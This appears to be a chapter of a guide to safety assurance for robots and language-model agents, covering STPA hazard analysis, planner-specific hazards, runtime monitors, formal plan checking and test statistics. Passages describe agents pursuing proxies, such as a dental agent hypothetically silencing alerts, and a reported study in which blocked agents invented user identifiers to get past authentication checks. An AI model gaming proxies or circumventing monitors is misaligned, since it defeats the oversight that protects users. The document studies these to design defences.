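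Leveson and Thomas claim that the four kinds cover every case. Braking too weakly, for example, falls under the second. The analyst applies the same four prompts to people's actions. A shift manager might restart a robot before the packer has moved away, or forget to stop one that is behaving strangely.

The method is particularly useful for accidents in which every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to switch off the descent engines at touchdown. When the landing legs unfolded, the sensors that detected the ground produced false signals. The software treated these signals as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements.

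Leveson and Thomas also insist on assuming the worst case. An analyst must include a late brake command even if there is a bumper, since the bumper might fail or not be enough. They report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

*RL-STPA* (2026) argues that the steps need reinterpreting for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. An analyst can still list the unsafe commands a trained planner might give. Finding their causes is harder, because the planner may not choose its actions by written rules that anyone could inspect.

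### Hazards peculiar to planners

A conventional machine can also brake too late, but a planner chooses how to reach its goal, which creates four further kinds of hazard.

**The agent may take the goal too literally.** *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby". A robot that puts the knife on the table follows the instruction but leaves the knife within the child's reach. A safer plan puts it in a drawer. Filtering out harmful instructions would not prevent this, because the instruction is not harmful.

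**It may cause harmful side effects.** In another of their examples, a robot that has to clean a television soaks a rag with cleaning fluid and wipes the screen. The liquid can damage the screen, but a check on the goal alone would count the plan as a success because the screen gets clean.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common such plans are across 12,279 tasks, in which a plan either triggers a defined danger or doesn't. They gave 23 language models a harder set of 1,044 tasks without telling them which actions were dangerous. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. The share of tasks a model completes safely is close to the share it can plan multiplied by the share in which it avoids danger. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 99.3% and 56.7%, which gives about 56%. When a model can already plan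 nearly every task, improving its planning hardly increases the share it completes safely.

The 28% figure shows that a model's skill at planning is poor evidence that its plans are safe. It is not an estimate of how often a household robot would do something dangerous, because the researchers built every task around a danger.

**The agent may pursue a proxy instead of the aim.** A proxy is something easy to measure that usually accompanies what people want. The dental agent's aim is a working booking service, but it might pursue a screen without alerts as a proxy. It could then switch off the alerts while patients still couldn't book. The Mars lander had a simpler version of this problem because its software relied on a signal that normally meant "landed". A planner can go further and search for actions that produce the signal.

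**The agent's steps may be safe individually but harmful in sequence.** Examples include the dental agent deleting backups, and the robot leaving a metal spoon in a microwave and later switching the microwave on.

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on single actions and whole plans. For single actions, a model read a description of the surroundings and judged whether one action was safe. For whole plans, it had to complete household tasks that needed about 21 steps, with about 12 hazards in each scene. Google's Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe single actions, partly by being cautious, since it also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. It completed 78.19% of the longer tasks safely, and no other model reached 65%.

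Some of that gap arises because the chance of a miss grows with the number of hazards. A model with an independent 0.8% chance of missing each hazard will miss at least one of twelve about 9% of the time. It can also fail by not finishing the task. But a team still can't use a high score on single actions as evidence about whole plans. These models also didn't have to see the room, because they had a perfect written description of it.

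About seven of the twelve hazards arose after the task was finished, such as a burner left on or a fridge left open. Other dangers are over by then. If a robot carries a knife past the grandson and puts it in a drawer, the final state of the kitchen won't show that he was in danger. *IS-Bench* (2025), another test of household agents, therefore ties some safety conditions to particular steps, such as turning on a stove. As *EMBGuard* (2026) explains, *IS-Bench* checks some conditions just before each action and others only at the end.

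### Clearing the table

Suppose the 80-year-old woman tells the home robot to clear the kitchen table. The table holds two plates, a pan just off the hob, and a pill box with the tablets she takes at eight in the evening.

The scenario starts with her instruction and ends when the robot has put everything away. The robot needs to know whether the pan is hot, whether the box contains medicine, whether there is a free heatproof surface, and who is in the flat. It then has two important decisions to make, one about the pan and one about the box. Part of the decision analysis might look like this:

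| What is true | What the robot believes | What the robot does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pan is hot and the grandson is away | The pan is hot | Puts it at the back of the hob, which is off | Safe |
| The pan is hot and the grandson is away | The pan is cool | Puts it on a plastic tray | Melted tray, possible burn |
| The pan is hot and the grandson is in the kitchen | The pan is hot and no child is present | Leaves it on the table to cool | He can pull it over himself |
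| The pan is cool | The pan is hot | Leaves it on the table | No harm, but the job is unfinished |
| The tablets are due and the grandson is away | The box holds medicine | Leaves it on the table | Safe |
| The tablets are due and the grandson is away | The box holds medicine | Locks it in a cabinet | She may miss a dose |
| The tablets are due and the grandson is in the kitchen | The box holds medicine and no child is present | Leaves it on the table | He may swallow the tablets |
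| The tablets are due and the grandson is away | The box is empty packaging | Throws it away | She may miss a dose |

*MADRA* (2025), which proposes a way for language models to debate the risks of a household instruction, lists storing medicine on the kitchen counter as unsafe and storing it in a locked cabinet as safe. That is good advice for a home with a toddler, but locking up the tablets could harm an old woman who takes them from the table every evening. If a toddler visits her at weekends, both dangers are present. None of the listed options is then safe for both people, so the team should add one, such as having the robot ask her where she wants the medicine.

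*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems (2026)* offers a way to find such conflicts. A language model examines the task alone, then adds the surroundings and finally the user, looking each time for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. For "Clear the table", the task alone suggests broken plates, the surroundings add the hot pan, and the user adds the missed dose. The model has to report unknown facts about the user instead of assuming that they are safe, so if nobody has told the robot when the woman takes her tablets, the analysis should record that as unknown.

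The team can now write hazardous scenarios in the form the guidance uses. In one, the robot is clearing the table, the pan is hot and a small child is in the kitchen, and the robot leaves the pan within the child's reach. In another, the robot is clearing the table, the woman's evening tablets are on it, and the robot puts them where she can't get them.

The four STPA prompts add details missing from the table. If the robot doesn't move the pan, the grandson may reach it. If the robot moves the pan while the woman is leaning across the table, it may burn her arm. If the robot picks up the pan before making space for it, it has to wait while holding the hot pan. If the robot opens its gripper before the pan is resting flat, the contents may spill.

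Finally, the team looks for the hazards peculiar to planners. The robot might follow the instruction to "clear" the table literally and remove the tablets too. As a side effect, it might leave a cupboard door open at the height of the woman's head. If its measure of success is an empty table in the camera image, putting the pill box on the floor would count as success. Sequence hazards, in which sensible steps combine to create a danger, are easier to miss. For example, the robot might put the pan at the back of the hob, which is a sensible place, and the pill box on the shelf above it, out of the grandson's reach. The woman would then lean over the hot pan to get her tablets at eight o'clock.

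After this exercise, the team also has to revise its first documents. The domain model needs to list medicine separately from other small objects, record when the woman takes it, and distinguish a flat with a child in it from one without. In the next stage of SACE, the team turns the hazardous scenarios into rules that the whole system must follow.

### How a reviewer finds a poor analysis

A long list of hazards proves little, as the 834-line HAZOP shows. A reviewer can learn more by choosing something from the domain model, such as the cat, and following it through the scenarios, decisions and hazards. If the cat appears only in the first document, the team probably described the flat and then analysed only the robot. The reviewer should also be able to trace every hazard back to a loss that the team has promised to prevent.

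The wording of individual entries can also reveal flaws in the analysis. "The robot burns the child" gives a result but not the decision or circumstances that led to it, so nobody can derive a safety rule from it. Leveson and Thomas warn against such entries, and against entries that describe what the controller believes instead of what is true. They also advise checking every box marked "not applicable", since an analyst may have written that to save time.

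Some omissions show up only when the team reviews the whole list of hazards. If every hazard begins with a failed sensor, the team has missed cases in which the robot has an accurate picture of the situation but chooses a bad action. If the list treats waiting or doing nothing as always safe, the team has missed cases like the insulin pump's, in which inaction is harmful. If the team left out hazards because "the scanner will stop it", it has relied on a protection that it still had to justify.

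Hawkins and colleagues recommend an independent review by someone with suitable qualifications and experience, or further analysis such as simulation. It helps if the reviewer visits the place and writes a short list of hazards before reading the team's. The carer may know that the woman keeps her tablets on the table because she forgets them anywhere else. The reviewer can also check whether the analysis would have included recent incidents with similar machines.

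Teams increasingly have language models draft this work, which gives the reviewer more to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such drafting tools. The hazards it finds include a model call that nobody logged, two documents wrongly attributed to different versions of the model, a tampered system description that steers the results, and a tool that emails the report before validation errors are resolved. A reviewer should ask for the tool's log and the exact description it received, and check that a person dealt with each error before the report went out.

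## Limiting what a wrong plan can do

A list of hazardous scenarios specifies what must not happen. To build the machine, engineers also need rules for what it must do instead, and a way to enforce those rules when the planner produces a bad plan.

### Turning hazards into rules

In the third stage of SACE, the team writes the **safe operating concept**, the rules the whole system must follow so that its hazardous scenarios don't end in harm. Hawkins and colleagues want each rule to describe behaviour that someone outside the machine could observe. For example, a rule could require a car to keep enough distance from the vehicle in front, but not specify the brake pressure, which engineers work out later, once they have a design.

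The guidance suggests fixed sentence patterns for the rules. For the home robot clearing the table, they might produce:

- While a child is in the flat, the robot shall not leave a hot object within the child's reach.
- When a person comes close to the moving arm, the robot shall slow the arm.
- If the robot loses track of a person in the room, then the robot shall stop the arm.

"While" introduces a rule for a lasting state, "when" introduces a rule for an event, and "if" introduces a rule for something unwanted, such as a fault. These patterns clarify the grammar, but the team still has to define "hot" as a temperature and "within reach" as a height above the floor.

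Most rules depend on assumptions that someone has to check. The safe distance between two cars depends on how hard each can brake and how slippery the road is. Rules can also conflict with the way people work. An insulin pump in a busy intensive care unit needs alarms, but in the guidance's example it also needs a rule against distracting the nurses unnecessarily.

Some rules apply only when part of the system has failed. If a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors, it can continue at low speed to a place where the passengers can get out. Hawkins and colleagues call this a reduced operating domain. Alternatively, the system can keep the same domain but do less within it. For example, if the dental agent can't reach the backup service, it might still restart servers but make no changes to the database.

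The concept also records what the team has decided counts as "sufficiently safe", which is hard to decide even for a familiar task like driving. The UK's Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority.

### Leaving the operating domain

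The team has justified its rules only for the operating domain, and a machine can end up outside that domain when conditions around it change. A flash flood can cover the road, or rain can turn to sleet and then snow while a farm robot is working in a field. In the seventh stage of SACE, the team shows that the machine will detect the domain's boundary and remain safe beyond it.

Machines often can't measure the boundary directly. In one of the guidance's examples, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain, which it estimates using the windscreen wipers' sensor. The wipers switch to their rapid setting before the rain reaches the limit, so the car errs on the safe side. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might similarly treat 12 km/h as its limit. The margin reduces flying time but allows for slow or inaccurate sensors. When conditions hover around the limit,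 the machine could switch in and out of autonomous operation every few seconds, so it may need to treat itself as outside the boundary for a minimum period.

Software agents have boundaries too. If the dental agent may change the test copy of the database but not the live one, a server name such as "bookings-test" is a poor way to tell them apart, because someone could give a live server that name. A unique identifier that the agent can't edit is better.

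Hawkins and colleagues also ask the team to examine every change between four states, defined by whether the system is inside or outside the domain and whether it is operating autonomously. The system should never start operating autonomously while outside the domain. A tester could check this by switching off the warehouse robot, pushing it into the yard and switching it on again.

Once outside the domain, the machine follows what the guidance calls a minimum risk strategy. It may return to the domain, as a submersible does by rising when it has sunk too deep, or hand over to a person who is ready to take control. Otherwise it needs a **fallback state**, a condition in which it can safely remain. A drone that normally lands when it loses contact needs a different fallback if the wind has carried it out to sea. A robot arm may drop its load when the power goes off, so cutting the power isn't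 always safe. If the dental agent stopped halfway through restructuring the database, it could leave every practice without bookings, so it should complete or undo the change before stopping.

### A planner, a simple controller and a switch

Something other than the planner has to enforce the rules, since nobody has proved that the planner will keep them. One long-established design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. It combines a capable but unproven planner, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, and a switch between them. It works as follows:

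1. The planner proposes its next action.
2. The switch predicts where that action would leave the machine by the time of the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the switch lets the action through.
4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the simple controller immediately.
5. The switch returns control to the planner once the machine is safe and stable.

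The third step is the difficult one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken a rule against collisions, but no controller can prevent the crash. The switch therefore has to act while the machine is still in a *recoverable* state, meaning one from which the simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

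The same arrangement can protect a human pilot. In 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio three times before an automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to show that the protective system doesn't depend on how the main controller makes decisions.

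Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or have the machine repeatedly simulate its escape manoeuvre as it moves. Calculating them in advance leaves less work for the machine's computer but is usually overcautious for complicated machines. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a proven backup controller by checking the backup controller's proposed commands while the machine runs. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. This approach still requires proof, but of the checks and the model of how the aircraft fly rather than of the backup controller.

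The switch is one form of **runtime monitor**, a separate mechanism that watches the agent and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Its separation from the planner needs close checking. If both rely on one camera, for example, low sun through a warehouse door can blind them at once.

### When a moving robot must brake

For a robot whose simple controller only brakes, the switching rule follows from school physics. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at speed v towards a shelf. It takes a reaction time t to detect the shelf and apply the brakes, and during that time it covers v × t. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate b, so it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/2b. The free distance d in front of the robot must therefore satisfy:

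d > v × t + v²/2b

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.45 metres during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, then another 0.75 metres while braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. The switch therefore has to trigger the brakes before the free distance falls to 1.2 metres. At twice the speed, the robot would need 3.9 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The switch also needs a margin for the time between checks. A common way to set it, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the machine's state could change in one interval. If the switch checks ten times a second and the 0.3 seconds doesn't already include the wait between checks, the robot could travel another 0.15 metres, which raises the threshold to 1.35 metres.

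The robot needs more room to stop for people than for shelves, because people may be walking towards it. It takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and a packer walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.08 metres in that time. Adding the robot's own stopping distance, and ignoring the margin between checks, gives 3.28 metres, so a scanner that detects people at four metres is good enough. A wet floor that halves the deceleration raises the distance to 5.63 metres, which is too far for the scanner. The team can keep the robot off wet floors, or define a reduced operating domain in which it travels at no more than 1.1 metres per second when the floor is wet. At that speed it needs just under four metres.

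*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves safety properties of this kind with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proofs cover all speeds, braking rates and reaction times, so a team can insert its own robot's figures. The paper defines "safe" in several ways. A robot has *passive safety* if it never hits anything while moving, provided that nothing around it exceeds a known speed. Such a robot could still stop in front of a forklift that has no room to brake. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave other vehicles enough space to stop, so the team needs to know how quickly a forklift driver reacts and how hard a forklift can brake.

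A robot that never moves would satisfy the stopping rule, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their safe robot can reach its destination and get through intersections.

### Checking a plan before it runs

An engineer can check the dental agent's plan before any of it runs. This requires a rule written in a formal language, a model of what each command does, and a checker that accepts or rejects the plan.

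Suppose the rule is that the agent may delete data only if a verified backup exists. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, an engineer could write:

G (delete(x) → verified_backup(x))

"G" means "at every step", and the arrow means that if the agent deletes x, a verified backup of x must exist at that moment. In the model, copying the data creates a backup, and restoring the copy on a spare server verifies it. Any later change to the data makes the backup out of date, so it no longer counts as verified.

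Now suppose the company asks the agent to remove appointment records that are more than ten years old, and it proposes this plan:

| Step | Verified backup afterwards? | Does the step satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the old records to the backup store | No | Yes |
| Restore the copy on a spare server and compare it | Yes | Yes |
| Empty the backup store to free disk space | No | Yes |
| Delete the old records | No | No |

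The checker goes through the plan using the model and rejects the plan before the first step runs. It would accept the plan without the step that empties the backup store.

### How an approved plan can still do harm

**The rule may be wrong.** If "delete" covers only the database's delete command, the agent can overwrite every record with blanks and the checker will accept the plan. The problem is worse when language models write the formal descriptions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do much better, but a grammatically valid formula will still look finished to an engineer who can't read the notation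 well.

**The model of the world may be wrong.** It might treat the backup store and the live database as separate when they share a disk. The proof would still hold for the model, but one disk failure would destroy both. Mitsch and colleagues point out that formal verification can rule out certain kinds of error in a model but can't show that the model is realistic. They propose monitors that check safety on the real robot as it runs.

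**Safe steps may add up to harm.** Suppose a rule allows the agent to delete old records only if they have a verified backup. The agent deletes some every night, and a routine job removes backups after thirty days. A month later, the first night's records are permanently lost, although every plan followed the rule. The team could require the agent to keep such backups permanently, but only if someone has noticed that the two jobs interact. A checker that examines one night's plan at a time won't detect the interaction.

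It also needs a complete plan to check. One tool in the survey, AgentProof, found structural defects in 27% of the 18 AI agent workflows it examined, and 55% failed a rule about human approval. AgentProof checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second, but each workflow has to be fixed in advance, and many agents choose their commands one at a time. A runtime monitor can check each command as it arrives, but not those the agent hasn't chosen yet. According to the survey, existing verified systems have between 5 and 30 actions, far fewer than a long software job may need.

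Earlier researchers avoided some of these difficulties by designing the decision-maker so that another program could inspect it. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster describe this approach in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013). A small program, the rational agent, makes the high-level decisions using an explicit list of beliefs, goals and plans. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program, then examines what the agent would choose under each combination of beliefs. In an earlier study, Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked a simple agent of this kind, designed to pilot a drone, against a small part of Britain's Rules of the Air.

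Such a proof shows that the agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. It doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true, so a team needs other evidence that its perception is reliable. A large language model has no explicit list of beliefs and plans for a checker to work through, but a team could put a small rational agent between the model and the machine to approve or refuse the model's proposals.

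### What happens after a block

The danger ends when a laser scanner stops the warehouse robot, but a software agent may try something else after a command is refused. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a study of simulated customer transactions in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, a gap the survey calls the "verifier tax". Some agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication checks.

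This is weak evidence about agents in general because it comes from one study of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which are small by current standards. The survey rates seven of its nine main findings, including this one, at the lowest level of certainty. A more capable model might give up sooner, or it might be better at finding workarounds.

Another system in the survey, Agent-C, makes the agent produce a permitted action instead of only refusing the forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task-completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The tests covered only retail and airline tasks, but they suggest that a refusal should come with an acceptable alternative. For example, if the dental agent tries to delete records without a backup, the monitor can block the deletion and return an instruction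 to make and test a backup first. After several refusals in a row, the monitor should stop the agent and alert the engineer on call.

### Three layers of checks

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent built on a language model needs separate checks at three stages because different information becomes available at each. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check that the residents are well, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting.

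The *user layer* checks the plan against the instruction and the home's policies before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, or that would send the robot into a room during rest hours or through a bathroom with its camera running. The *operational layer* uses the sensors to decide whether the robot may act in current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, which is closed for a clinical procedure, and imposes a speed limit in a dim corridor. The *functional layer* controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of the arm as it hands over a glass. If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, it reports the problem to the layers above and the robot makes a new plan.

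Bensalem and colleagues claim that no design with fewer than three layers can be adequate. They accept that one component could make all three checks at the right times, but they count this as three layers in one component, so the claim is partly a matter of definition. It is most useful for prompting reviewers to ask whether each check has the information it needs when it runs. For example, a filter that reads only the instruction can't detect that Room 15 is closed.

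A team can also use the three layers to calculate the minimum probability that the whole system works. If the layers do their jobs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three succeed with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, even if their failures are related. Three layers at 99% each therefore give at least 97%. That isn't very reassuring, because a home robot that carries out twenty requests a day could meet this minimum and still mishandle about four a week. Bensalem and colleagues give only illustrative figures. They also warn that the probabilities are hard to estimate, because each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, and that a team must estimate them again whenever the language model changes.

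Each layer protects against a different danger, so one cannot replace another. Even a perfect force limit will not stop a plan that enters the wrong room. A second check against the same danger helps only if it can catch errors that the first misses. If the planner and its checker use the same language model, both may misread a phrase like "the old one" in the same way.

### How much the planner still has to prove

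Hobbs and colleagues make a strong case for concentrating verification effort on the limiter rather than the planner. A planner may have millions of learned parameters and a new version every few months, while the limiter's stopping rule can be written in one line. A more complex planner doesn't make the rule harder to prove, and developers can replace the planner without repeating the proof.

This is largely right for the warehouse robot's collisions. The danger is physical, and a scanner can measure it. Standing still is nearly always safe, and the brakes work the same way whatever the plan, so a bad route wastes time rather than injuring anyone.

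The planner's quality still affects safety, because a limiter can fail too. Suppose the stopping function fails once in every 10,000 times a robot needs it. If each of fifty robots needs it once a day, the warehouse should expect nearly two failures a year. With a better planner, each robot might need it only once a month, which would reduce this to one failure in about seventeen years. The team doesn't have to prove the planner safe, but it should measure how often the planner triggers the limiter, both initially and after every update. Hobbs and colleagues say that a limiter adds to confidence in the planner and doesn't replace it.

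The argument fails when no safe action is available. If the home robot is carrying a hot pan and the grandson runs underneath it, stopping leaves the pan above his head, and lowering it or moving it away could burn him. The limiter has to act earlier, by preventing the robot from picking up a hot pan while a child is in the flat. Aircraft designers face a similar problem because a fixed-wing plane can't stop in the air, so they make sure it can always reach a safe circle to fly in. A team that can't identify a safe fallback that its own machine can always reach has no basis for leaving the planner unproven.

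Harm that depends on what an action means is even harder to prevent with limits. The home robot can drop the woman's tablets into the bin without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance. The dental agent can send one patient's treatment details to another in a correctly formatted message. To prevent these mistakes, a limiter would have to recognise medicine or match the details to the right patient. It would then need some of the planner's understanding, which would be just as hard to prove.

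Restricting what an agent can do or know makes some of these harms simpler to prevent. The robot's designers can forbid it to put anything in the bin until the woman has agreed. The company can withhold treatment details from the dental agent, so that it has none to send. Both measures make the agent less useful, and the woman may tire of answering questions about old envelopes. If a team won't accept these drawbacks, it needs direct evidence about the planner's decisions.

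The balance therefore varies from hazard to hazard within the same machine:

| Hazard | What can limit it | What the team still has to show about the planner |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse robot hits a packer | A scanner and brakes that follow the stopping rule | How often it triggers the brakes |
| The home robot burns the grandson | A ban on carrying hot objects while a child is in the flat | That it detects the child and the heat, if the ban relies on its perception |
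| The home robot throws away the tablets | The woman's agreement before it uses the bin | That it describes the object correctly when it asks her |
| The dental agent deletes records | A checker and backups that the agent can't delete | How it behaves after a refusal |
| The dental agent sends details to the wrong patient | Withholding the details | How often it confuses patients, if it needs the details |

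When the possible harm is small, a limiter may not be worth having. It adds cost and more parts that can fail, and gives an attacker another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one where a simple controller could do the whole job or where engineers can test the main controller exhaustively, and they warn that it may needlessly complicate a system that isn't critical. For the agent that renames photo files, a copy of the originals is enough. The home robot and the dental agent need limits wherever those work, and their planners need to be tested for anything the limits can't prevent.

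## Testing the agent and knowing what the results prove

Even with good limits in place, a team has to show that the home robot's camera detects a child, that the warehouse robot stops on a wet floor, and that the dental agent asks for clarification when an instruction is vague. Teams usually show this with tests. How much passing every test proves depends on the number of trials, how much they differed and how closely they resembled real use.

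### From single parts to real users

It makes sense to run cheaper and safer tests first, and to expose people to the agent only after those tests have found most of its mistakes. A sandbox, in the third row below, is an isolated copy of a system in which software cannot harm anything outside it.

| Stage | Warehouse robot | Dental agent | What the stage can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned components | The person detector sorts stored images | The model judges single commands | How the whole system behaves |
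| Simulation | The planner runs thousands of simulated shifts | The agent repairs a simulated service | The effect of anything the simulation leaves out |
| Closed site or sandbox | The real robot meets dummies in an empty hall | The agent works on copied servers with invented patients | How real staff and customers behave |
| Supervised trial | The robot works a shift while someone holds a stop button | An engineer approves each command on the live service | What happens when nobody corrects the agent |
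| Limited release | The robot works alone in one hall | The agent serves five practices | How often rare failures occur |

If the team changes the agent after a failure, it has to repeat any earlier stage that the change could affect.

For the first stage, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for components that learn from data. The stages cover the component's role in the machine, requirements, data, training, verification and installation.

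Their main example is the part of a driverless car that detects stop signs. When a sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the detector must locate it correctly in 95% of video frames. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The team then converts these requirements into the accuracy scores that machine-learning engineers use, and lists the rain, fog, glare and damage in which the detector must still reach those scores.

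Such figures mean little unless we know how the rest of the car uses the detections. At 30 frames per second, a 1% rate of false detections would produce a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the car has to detect a sign in several frames before it brakes.

AMLAS requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and compare candidate models on the second. If they keep choosing whichever model scores best, they gradually fit their choice to the second set, so they don't get access to the third, the verification data, until they consider the model finished. The verification data should contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light, so a model's score on it doesn't predict its average accuracy on the road.

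Paterson and colleagues wrote the method mainly for traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than for large language models, so it suits the warehouse robot's person detector. The dental company can apply the principle of testing on data the model hasn't seen, but it rents its model and probably can't find out what the developer trained it on. The company's safest course is to write its own test jobs and keep them private.

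### Planning and recording the tests

The last stage of SACE covers tests of the assembled parts and the whole machine. Hawkins and colleagues revised this stage's documents and argument in July 2026. A team using SACE first writes a Verification Strategy, which explains how simulation, physical tests and any mathematical proofs together give enough evidence. A Verification Plan then lists each test and its required result. The plan must also justify the choice of tests against the safety requirements, the features of the operating domain and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and rare events that could do serious harm.

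The Verification Log records who did what and when, what went wrong and how they fixed it. Suppose the warehouse robot fails two of 102 braking tests and an engineer blames a loose cable. A report that listed only the 100 passes would hide the failures, but a reviewer with the log can ask whether the cable could work loose in service. The results go into a separate document. The final argument has to show that the robot passed, that the tests were sufficient and that the team ran them in a trustworthy way.

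Hawkins and colleagues don't say how many tests are enough. They write that sufficiency is hard to justify, partly because there are no accepted standards for testing autonomous systems.

Tests of the real machine in its real surroundings give the most directly relevant evidence, but nobody can test every situation. Simulation can start before the machine is built and can include events too rare or dangerous to stage, but the team has to show that the simulated world resembles the real one. "In-the-loop" simulation brings the two closer by using signals from real components, such as a warehouse robot's scanner. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with formal proofs and recommend combining them with testing.

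### What a clean run proves

Suppose an agent fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. The probability of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about 3/n of the time. That bound is 1% after 300 trials and one in a thousand after about 3,000. A single failure among those 3,000 trials raises the bound to about one in 630.

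The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a machine fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a team needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one robot 342 years, or fifty robots nearly seven years, running continuously. Once in a million hours is the highest dangerous failure rate allowed at performance level d, which the warehouse robot's stopping function must meet. The home robot needs level e, which would take at least ten times as long to demonstrate.

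A team can shorten the testing by staging the dangerous moment. If a packer steps in front of the robot once in a thousand hours, and the team can tolerate one dangerous failure in a million hours, then the robot must fail to stop in no more than one in a thousand such encounters. About 3,000 tests with a dummy, all without a failure, would support the claim that it meets this limit. At one test every two minutes, running continuously, they would take just over four days.

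This is a large saving, but the team has to know how often packers step out, and the dummy has to appear at the same speeds, angles and light levels as real packers. The tests also cover only the hazard that the team staged, whereas three million hours of ordinary work might expose hazards that nobody had listed.

### When a thousand trials count as a hundred

The 3/n rule fails when trials share a cause of failure. A detector that misses a stop sign behind a branch will probably miss it again in the next frame, so ten frames of one sign provide much less evidence than frames of ten different signs. Low sun through the same row of windows can blind all fifty robots that run the same software. Hours from an older version of the software count only if the team can explain why the change doesn't matter.

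Language models produce a similar pattern. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, runs each of its software tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

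Suppose a team reports 3,000 runs without a failure, from 100 situations repeated 30 times each. If the agent does the same thing each time a situation is repeated, the team has only 100 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. The team would learn much more from testing more varied situations than from further repeats.

Testing alone can't show that an agent capable of severe harm is safe enough to use. The required failure rate is too low to demonstrate in ordinary use, staged tests cover only known hazards, and the model may be replaced before the team has finished testing it. The team also needs design limits that it can analyse separately, and tests to show that those limits work.

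### Long jobs and repeated jobs

Even a small error rate matters in a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To reach 99% over the whole job, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. A software agent can often read an error message and try again, so it may do better, but it can't recover a record after deleting the only copy.

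Averages also don't show how reliably an agent does the same job every day. Testers can measure this by counting the tasks on which it succeeds in all of k attempts. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results varied, its average across the three groups would be 50%, and it would succeed six times out of six on about 34% of tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same average but would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks.

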